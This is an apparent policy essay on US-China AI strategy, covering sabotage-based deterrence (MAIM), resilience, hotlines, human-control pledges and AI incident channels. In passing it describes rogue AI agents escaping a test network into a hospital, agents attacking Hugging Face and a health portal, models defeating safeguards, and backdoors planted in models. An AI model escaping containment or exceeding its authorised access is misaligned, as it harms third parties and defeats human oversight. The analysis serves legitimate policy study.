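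Rivalry between states also makes it harder to switch an AI off. Michael Vermeer of RAND, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argues that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide. If one large country refused, the AI could keep running there. Goldstein suggests that states should commit to intervening if AI systems rebel in a weak country, but rival states might instead arm opposite sides, as the superpowers often did in civil wars during the Cold War.

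Competition could undermine the legal proposal as well. If one country gave AI systems property rights with strict duties attached, another could attract them by offering the same rights with fewer duties. Competition would also give AI systems less reason to attack, because an AI that could work elsewhere would have less to fear from a government that cheated it. But each government would have to wonder whether its rival had made a secret deal with an AI, and that suspicion alone could lead it to make one of its own.

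## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and resilience as the alternative

A government that fears a rival's AI could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built *Superintelligence Strategy* around this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If every state expected this, none would make the bid.

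### How MAIM is supposed to work

If one state builds superintelligence and controls it, its rivals are at that state's mercy, and if it loses control, the machine may overpower them. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project early. Hendrycks and colleagues also think rivals could do so fairly easily, so they claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy.

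Sabotage could begin with spying on a rival's laboratories. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missiles could destroy the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

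Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep this deterrence stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would improve their cyberattacks to rely less on missiles, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely run chatbots, eventually with the help of inspections. They would also avoid protecting their data centres too well, following the precedent of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

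The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the army, for instance by making chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan. Nonproliferation is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a laboratory's security would have to stop a terrorist group but still let in a superpower's hackers.

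Oscar Delaney of IAPS distinguishes the forecast that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage from the recommendation that they should. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad. For the threat to keep the peace, rivals must be able to detect a bid for dominance before it succeeds, sabotage has to work, and the victim must not respond with a major war. Leaders also have to understand all this before they decide to race.

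### Whether rivals could see a bid coming

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see from outside. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American ones, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. States could also overestimate a rival's progress. For example, China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and appear to be racing to build superintelligence.

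There are also many laboratories to watch, at least a dozen in the United States alone. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because security at American laboratories is lax, although many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps foreign observers. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the underlying work too, so the state being watched can't tell whether the spying is meant to support deterrence or to help the other side catch up.

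When the stakes are high, a state may have reason to sabotage projects that are probably harmless. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units by ignoring a project that leads to superintelligence, while sabotage always works and brings an expected loss of 50 from retaliation. The state should then attack any project that it thinks has more than a 5% chance of leading to superintelligence. If better cyberattacks and remote data centres reduce the expected loss from retaliation to 5, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Making sabotage safer would therefore make it more common, and many of the targets would be harmless.

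Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least calls for more transparency. (Hendrycks is the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both this reply and Arnold's criticism.) They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, since a frightened government might attack under any policy. But under MAIM an attack is the expected response, so a misreading is more likely to lead to one.

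The critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Both its ability and its will to act must be credible. The threatened harm must exceed what the other side could gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis judges that MAIM in its present form falls short of what stable deterrence requires.

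Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from AI that helps human researchers. They add that a red line need not be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

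But vagueness about the response weakens deterrence less than vagueness about the act that would trigger it. Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example. Washington leaves open what it would do if China attacked the island, but everybody would recognize the attack. Automated research has no such clear starting point. Claude's share of the research at Anthropic rose steeply during 2026, and if it keeps rising by a few percentage points a month, it is hard to say in which month Beijing should resort to sabotage. Delaney points out that the United States could advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Anthropic also published its figures voluntarily, and a company that expected sabotage once its figures reached a certain level would have a good reason to stop publishing them.

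### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is an easy target. The most advanced systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories are poorly protected against spies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM soon after its publication. As Mazarr summarizes their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's position, because spoiling a training run is much easier than destroying an industry. But if several American companies are close to superintelligence, spoiling one company's run may gain China only a few weeks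 before another company gets there.

Delaney mentions two ways around this. A few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years, though that would be a nuclear attack. A much cheaper method is to plant malicious code in an American model, or claim to have done so. The army might then not trust the model with anything important, which would remove much of the military advantage even if the code didn't exist.

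The target can also prepare for sabotage by spreading its training across many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money away from research. The race would therefore slow while the target prepared, but a target that finished preparing would be much harder to stop.

Even effective sabotage might not deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND researchers' objection that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since either way it loses the programme. The point is easier to see in a formula. Let $G$ be what a state gains by completing superintelligence, $s$ the chance that sabotage stops it, and $K$ how much worse off the state is after being sabotaged than if it had held back. Racing pays if

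$$(1-s)\,G > s\,K.$$

If $K$ is zero, the expected gain from racing is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If $G$ is 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, $K$ has to be at least about 11 to deter racing. If sabotage works only half the time, $K$ has to be at least 100.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would face rising sabotage and would have to spend heavily on protection, which increases $K$. They add that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't prevent the race, because a state that expects sabotage of fully automated research may choose a less dangerous method. A stronger answer follows from the formula, because $K$ also depends on the value of holding back, which is much higher if the rival holds back too. A threat of sabotage combined with an offer of mutual limits would therefore deter better than the threat alone.

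### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Delaney considers a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China sabotages its projects, and he puts the chance that Washington would back down at about 60%. He argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange, which would make a settlement easier. If China kept racing while it sabotaged American projects, he expects that the United States would probably escalate. American hawks might also win the argument simply because giving in looked weak.

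Retaliation in kind might not deter the side that is behind, although it would be the obvious way to keep the conflict small. Mueller, in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, compares this to chess, where a losing player may willingly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter China from attacking American AI, Washington would therefore have to threaten something that China values more than its own AI programme. A limited response is safer once an attack has happened, but a government has reason to threaten a larger response to prevent the attack.

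The same problem affects where states build data centres. Under MAIM, they should be remote so that sabotage kills few people. But Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. A government that mainly wanted to deter attacks on its data centres might be tempted to build them near civilians instead. Using civilians this way would be grim, but the reasoning is familiar from nuclear strategy.

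Sabotage is also less likely to start a war if the victim can't tell who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project deters its owner whoever the attacker is. But they also want states to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is hard to use this way, because the victim might take it for a software fault or for a rogue agent like those that attacked Hugging Face, and wouldn't know whom to negotiate with.

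The risk of war also accumulates with repeated sabotage. Suppose each attack delays a project by three months and has a 2% chance of starting a major war. Holding the project back for five years would take 20 attacks, with about a 33% chance that at least one would start a major war. MAIM is therefore safe only if states rarely have to carry out the threat.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to disrupt that pursuit is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but the first attack would probably come before it did, and the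 public in the country under attack would see foreigners wrecking an ordinary company.

### Whether leaders would expect it

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an earlier critique by Wildeford and Delaney, sets out what each government would have to prefer for deterrence to work. China would have to prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States would have to prefer giving up some AI development to war with China. Each government would also have to know the other's preference.

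Delaney later estimated probabilities for a similar chain of premises. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought China was 60% likely to attack American AI, and the United States 60% likely to back down if attacked. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require this, because he estimated each one assuming the earlier ones were true.

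His 25% is more a forecast of successful sabotage than of successful deterrence, because he counts China as having attacked only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. It leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out.

A threat also has to reach the people it is meant for. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that intelligence services on both sides understand the stakes, and they note that these services routinely spy on foreign laboratories and prepare cyberattacks. They are probably right, but a secret plan for sabotage does not deter anyone. Mazarr observes that neither government seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long, gradual competition. Delaney points out that many of China's past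 "final warnings" came to little, so Washington might not believe a new one. China might then have to carry out some sabotage before anyone took the threat seriously.

### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Mazarr argues that MAIM, despite the similar name, reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence rested on secure second strikes, so each superpower could wait, even when it was frightened. MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first, and to do so before it is certain of the danger. In their 2025 critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

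Arnold describes how this might happen. Each side fears that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to data centres instead of bombers.

Data centres differ from missiles in ways that partly favour MAIM. A country can't launch a data centre at an enemy, and if it loses all its data centres, it still has its nuclear weapons. Exposed data centres should therefore cause less panic than exposed missiles. But their owner can still rush to finish a system before an attack. The RAND researchers also noted that a state that reached superintelligence in time could use it to prevent the attack.

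Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD deter in different ways, and say that they offered the comparison with MAD only as a teaching aid. They now compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and hope that it will hold for some years until states can move to something easier to verify. This comparison is more accurate but not encouraging, because the threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up its programme, the strikes of 2025 only delayed it, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

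### Resilient Equilibrium

In 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks a series of separate dangers is more likely than a single grab for world power. Some would come from terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and others from AI systems that cause harm on their own. He thought the first serious cases might be only months away. The attack on Hugging Face in July fits his description quite well, and sabotage between governments would not have prevented it.

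Under this strategy, the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as AI-assisted biological terrorism. Each would also show restraint in using its new capabilities, so that the other had less reason to expect to be subjugated.

The second element is better intelligence gathering. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about foreign AI, notice misuse and loss of control early, and be able to trace attacks. MAIM's supporters want much the same information. A mistake would be less dangerous under Mazarr's strategy, however, because a government that overestimated its rival would spend more on research or defence instead of attacking.

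The United States would also keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, which is in slight tension with the promise of restraint. If two states only want to stay level, but each overestimates the other, they will race as hard as if both wanted to win.

Mazarr's proposal centres on resilience. States would disperse, hide and defend their data centres so that no rival could hope to destroy them in one blow. They would also protect power grids, improve cybersecurity, train the public, prepare to run essential services while some systems are down, and work on keeping AI under control. Mazarr wants this resilience to deter attack as a secure second-strike capability did in the Cold War, by ensuring that an attacker could never expect to escape retaliation.

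Other RAND researchers make similar proposals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also borrow from Cold War nuclear strategy. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Jackson's RAND paper on AI competition adds that resilience becomes more valuable as accidents become more severe and spread more easily through supply chains and infrastructure. A country would therefore benefit from much of its spending on resilience even if no rival ever attacked.

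Formal work from 2026 gives some support to the cooperative part. Root's game models allow for cooperation that would support nonproliferation. This suits both strategies, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

Building resilience could provoke an attack, a risk that Mazarr doesn't discuss. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its AI projects while refusing transparency. If Washington followed Mazarr and moved its data centres underground, a Chinese government that thought in MAIM's terms might conclude that it was losing its last chance to stop American superintelligence, and attack before the work was finished. Washington could lower this risk by letting foreign inspectors in as it built the defences, but companies with secrets to protect would probably object.

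### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts ways of averting attacks on AI into three strategies. Denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, punishment makes it look too harmful to the attacker, and reassurance makes a state more content to leave its rival alone. He counts attacking the enemy's weapons first as a form of denial, but warns that this could start the war it was meant to avoid.

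| | Denial | Punishment | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAIM** | Little, since data centres stay exposed | Little, since it works best if victims respond mildly | Keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, and make no bid for dominance |
| **Resilient Equilibrium** | Disperse, hide and defend AI projects | Keep the ability to retaliate by many means | Pledge not to attack, and show restraint |

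In Mueller's terms, a state living under MAIM would protect its own projects almost entirely by reassurance, although MAIM sounds like the more threatening of the two proposals. The state would show its rivals that it was not making a bid for dominance, and leave them able to act if it did. Mueller cites *Superintelligence Strategy* as a source for the idea of staying vulnerable to reassure a rival. He doubts that staying vulnerable would be easy for the United States, where private companies own most of the AI industry and much of it is duplicated. This vulnerability would also reassure China only if Chinese leaders believed they could do enough damage to stop a bid.

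Each strategy has a weakness. Denial requires building defenses in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever was left unprotected. Punishment works fairly well against missile strikes, because nobody could launch one against the United States anonymously, but much less well against sabotage that a government can deny. Reassurance depends on reputation, which changes slowly, and rivals tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Mueller suggests rewards that continue only as long as both sides behave, such as technology exchange between American and Chinese companies, though shared technology could also make a rival better at attacking.

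Mueller expects governments to mix the strategies, but warns that they can't maximize protection and vulnerability at once. This is the main choice between Mazarr's approach and Hendrycks's. Some measures don't require making it. Mueller regards the ability to trace attacks as clearly desirable, and many kinds of resilience threaten nobody. Delaney recommends research on verification and on making AI safe whether or not one favours MAIM. On the remaining questions, Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree, because the answers depend on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

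### If the transition is sudden

Mazarr says that his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments that feel more like a brink than a gradual path, but doesn't explain how they would work. Some of his four elements would probably hold up better than others at such moments. A government that expected to lose its independence within months would have little reason to keep a pledge not to attack. Staying level with rivals in AI might become impossible, since a gap of a few months matters far more when AI improves very fast.

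Resilience would be more reliable than threatened sabotage. Mueller points out that protective measures, unlike threats and promises, are mostly unconditional. A state takes them in advance, so nobody has to interpret ambiguous evidence or make a decision in time. Dispersed data centres and isolated command systems would still be in place after a breakthrough. But they would not stop a rival from pulling ahead. A state that fell far behind would depend on its nuclear weapons to stay independent, and Resilient Equilibrium would then be only as good as those weapons. If Fearon is right that AI can't defeat a nuclear deterrent, relying on them is a fairly strong position.

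MAIM also works poorly if the transition is very sudden, because a state has to notice the danger, decide what to do and attack before the project is finished. If this takes four months, the state can act in time when the step from fully automated research to superintelligence takes a year, but not when it takes two weeks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis worries that the step could take only days or weeks, but they say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that if the transition were very slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, and China would then have nothing to prevent. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest when progress is fast enough to threaten a rival's independence but slow enough for the rival to stop it. The case also requires that nuclear weapons no longer protect the side that is behind.

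The successor view adds another argument for MAIM. If a rival's AI is escaping human control, nuclear deterrence may not help, and other countries might have good reason to disable that AI. Mazarr's pledge would forbid this unless it made an exception for loss of control. With that exception, each government would have to judge from outside whether the other still controlled its AI, and would again be threatening to attack on ambiguous evidence.

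## Communication channels and pledges of human control

Ambiguous evidence is less dangerous if rival governments can explain it to each other. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications and hotlines, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. They are cheap and need no inspectors, so hostile governments often agree on them first. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to American officials, the two countries' leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI.

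### What a hotline can change

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened in August 1963. It was a teleprinter line, because written messages give translators time and leave less room for misunderstanding. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet leaders had to take his word for it, but they received an innocent explanation for the flights before they had to guess at one.

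The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years and sometimes collided. The two navies promised to keep clear of each other, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they sailed. Dangerous incidents became rarer, but in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Rules of seamanship could not settle the governments' disagreement about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

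In the formula for crisis stability, a state strikes when its estimate of the chance of an imminent attack, $p$, exceeds $(P-F)/(P-S)$. Johnson's message could lower $p$ within minutes, but it had no effect on that threshold. A government that fears what its rival's AI will be able to do in five years puts a low value on peace, $P$, and a hotline won't raise it much. Confidence-building measures therefore help against accidents and false alarms but do little about preventive attack or racing.

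Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the American and Chinese plans for a dialogue and an incident channel in the same way. She doesn't count them as arms control, because they would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power and they come with no enforcement or verification. But she thinks they might reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments want AI for intelligence, targeting and command, and both worry about its influence on nuclear decisions. A Chinese position paper of 2021 warned that military AI could worsen miscalculation and damage strategic stability, and a channel could address that kind of danger. But Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the ruling party's security, so it might want the talks to cover matters that Washington would refuse to discuss.

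Lonergan expects the Cold War record to be only a partial guide, since both the politics and the technology are different. It seems especially important that a government may learn of an AI incident later than it would learn of a collision at sea. A captain knows at once that his ship has hit something, and he works for the government that has to explain it, whereas an AI company may not know for days that its agent has broken into a foreign network, and its government may find out even later.

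### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North American relations. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). She argues that practical cooperation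 should exist alongside competition.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials in both countries had become more worried after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, because it could carry out cyberattacks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He wanted to put American practices and values into the rules and spread them to the world. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether this was meant to improve safety or to lock in the American lead.

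The talks did not take place until September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of wider trade consultations. Xi met Trump at the White House later that month.

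The two governments' accounts of that meeting emphasize different points. The American fact sheet, as Lonergan quotes it, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The Chinese account said the two countries could keep discussing AI's benefits and risks and could work together against its misuse. It added that AI must stay under human control, a point absent from the quoted American text. The Chinese passages do not mention a deadline or a channel.

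The difference may be one of emphasis. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent repeated on 10 November that both sides had agreed to a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

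### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

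| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with an exchange due by November, and a channel for incidents | Continued dialogue, joint prevention of misuse, and AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in major military action (Bessent) and "joint guardrails" (Trump) | More cooperation on AI, AI under human control, and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" |

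The American account of the Shenzhen talks comes from interviews and remarks to reporters. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

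The action plan on "strategic stability" doesn't commit either side to anything about missiles or AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the phrase from the Chinese account of the meeting, where it describes the overall relationship the two sides promised to build. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin on the same trip, and the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

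It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Experts had expected it around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials since. The leaders' conversation, which lasted about an hour and also covered trade, may have been the only exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

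Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought before Shenzhen that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He told a panel, VOA reported, that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. On this view, the vagueness of the November statements isn't surprising, and a working channel would be a bigger achievement than another summit.

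### Promises that nobody can check

Bessent gave two versions of the Shenzhen understanding in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If an officer approved a drone attack and software then chose 300 targets, that would break the first version but arguably keep the second. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. They also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

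Monitoring these pledges would be very hard. From outside, a command centre where officers think about each recommendation looks the same as one where they approve everything within two seconds. A government could also keep its pledge for years and then remove the human step with a software update on the first day of a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that the Chinese army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies do.

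Some promises are believable without inspection because the party making them has little reason to break them. The Lima statement is fairly believable from the United States, whose secure second-strike capability leaves it little reason to automate a launch. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to trust because, in a battle between drone fleets, the side that waits for people to approve each step could lose. Both armies would therefore have strong reasons to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

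The Lima statement also covers only the final decision. Perry World House (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to reject letting a machine decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. But they have not made formal commitments against it.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to go further, adopting by a large majority a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which include warning systems and radio links as well as the order to fire. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already said that humans would control its nuclear decisions, so it probably voted no because it didn't want other countries to constrain its command system, not because it wanted a machine to control launches. The resolution isn't binding and, like the Lima statement, provides no way to check what nuclear powers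 do.

Such promises are still useful because they give officials and officers who oppose automation an argument to use inside their own government, and they make it more embarrassing for a country to openly adopt machine control. Perry World House also rejects the common complaint that AI changes too fast for agreements to be useful, arguing that armies take years to absorb new technology. That seems right for nuclear command, where old equipment stays in service for decades, but a country losing a war might automate in weeks.

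A pledge of human control also depends on people being able to keep it. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If people cannot control such a system, two governments could make the pledge in good faith and both be unable to keep it.

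### How an incident channel could work

The channel is the more practical part of the September agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and have technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thinks the channel would stay useful in tense periods only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

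Karson and Koh offer a fuller design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models from the leading American companies. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical information about shared risks such as accidents, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Officials would use it regularly between emergencies to keep it working. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments are quick to suspend military contacts during political disputes.

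In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger arrangement, a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, through which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, and would include military and industry representatives. The reviews resemble the annual meetings under the 1972 naval agreement, and those meetings probably did as much for safety as the agreement's rules.

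Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions the possibility of an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital. For example, an American company could be testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test network and gets into the computers of a hospital in Wuhan. Doctors there might lose access to patient records and cancel operations. This scenario is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

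The company first has to recognize that the agents are its own. OpenAI did not recognize its agents until a week after their July attack on Hugging Face ended, and after a delay that long, patients in Wuhan could have died. Once the company knows, the law should require it to tell the American government within hours, because its lawyers may prefer to wait. Karson and Koh accept that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they would still set up the channel now because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

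The American official who gets the report must decide whether it meets the threshold. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". An event at one hospital might not qualify, even if it put several patients at risk. Triolo suggests a broader trigger, an autonomous agent's unauthorized access to another country's systems. This would catch the problem before anyone was hurt, but it could also produce so many alerts that nobody read them carefully. A sensible compromise would be to list minor intrusions in a weekly report and reserve urgent messages for hospitals, power grids and anything military. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

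Chinese officials then have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose relations are tense and they initially think there is a 50% chance the attack was deliberate. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows their estimate after each action Washington might take.

| What Washington does | How often after an accident | How often after a deliberate attack | Chinese estimate that the attack was deliberate |
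|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a notice | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Stays silent | 10% | 70% | 88% |
| Sends a notice, but learns of few accidents in time | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Sends a notice with a working way to stop the agent | 90% | 5% | 5% |

If Washington normally reports accidents, a notice halves China's estimate of the probability that an incident was an attack, but silence raises it. That is dangerous when Washington is silent only because a company hasn't told it about an accident. If Washington learns of accidents so rarely that it sends notices no more often after an accident than after an attack, Beijing learns nothing from a notice. Karson and Koh may therefore be too relaxed about starting notifications before domestic reporting is in place, unless both sides understand that silence is weak evidence of an attack in the early years.

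The last row suggests that a good message should help the recipient stop the attack, since an attacker can easily claim that it was an accident but would be reluctant to help end it. The notice should therefore give the addresses the agent is using and the commands that will shut it down, which hospital technicians can test for themselves. The most useful sentence in this case would be an admission that the agent was American. Karson and Koh say that the channel is not a place for attribution, but that rule should at least let a government identify its own agents.

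Secrecy would limit how much else Washington could say. A full explanation might reveal how the model defeated its safeguards, which could help China attack American systems or build a similar model. China might not want to describe the weaknesses in its hospital network either. Its officials have some reason for caution. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, has recommended dialogue partly as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. These concerns are one reason to limit urgent messages to what the other side needs to stop the damage. For the regular meetings, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts share research on assessing models without bargaining over it, and leave discussion of red lines until there is more trust.

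### Calls that go unanswered

The United States and China already have hotlines, but these have often failed when needed. Karson and Koh recall that China didn't answer calls on the Beijing-Washington line after American aircraft bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The telephone link between the two defence ministries went unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on that link require 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless in the Wuhan case.

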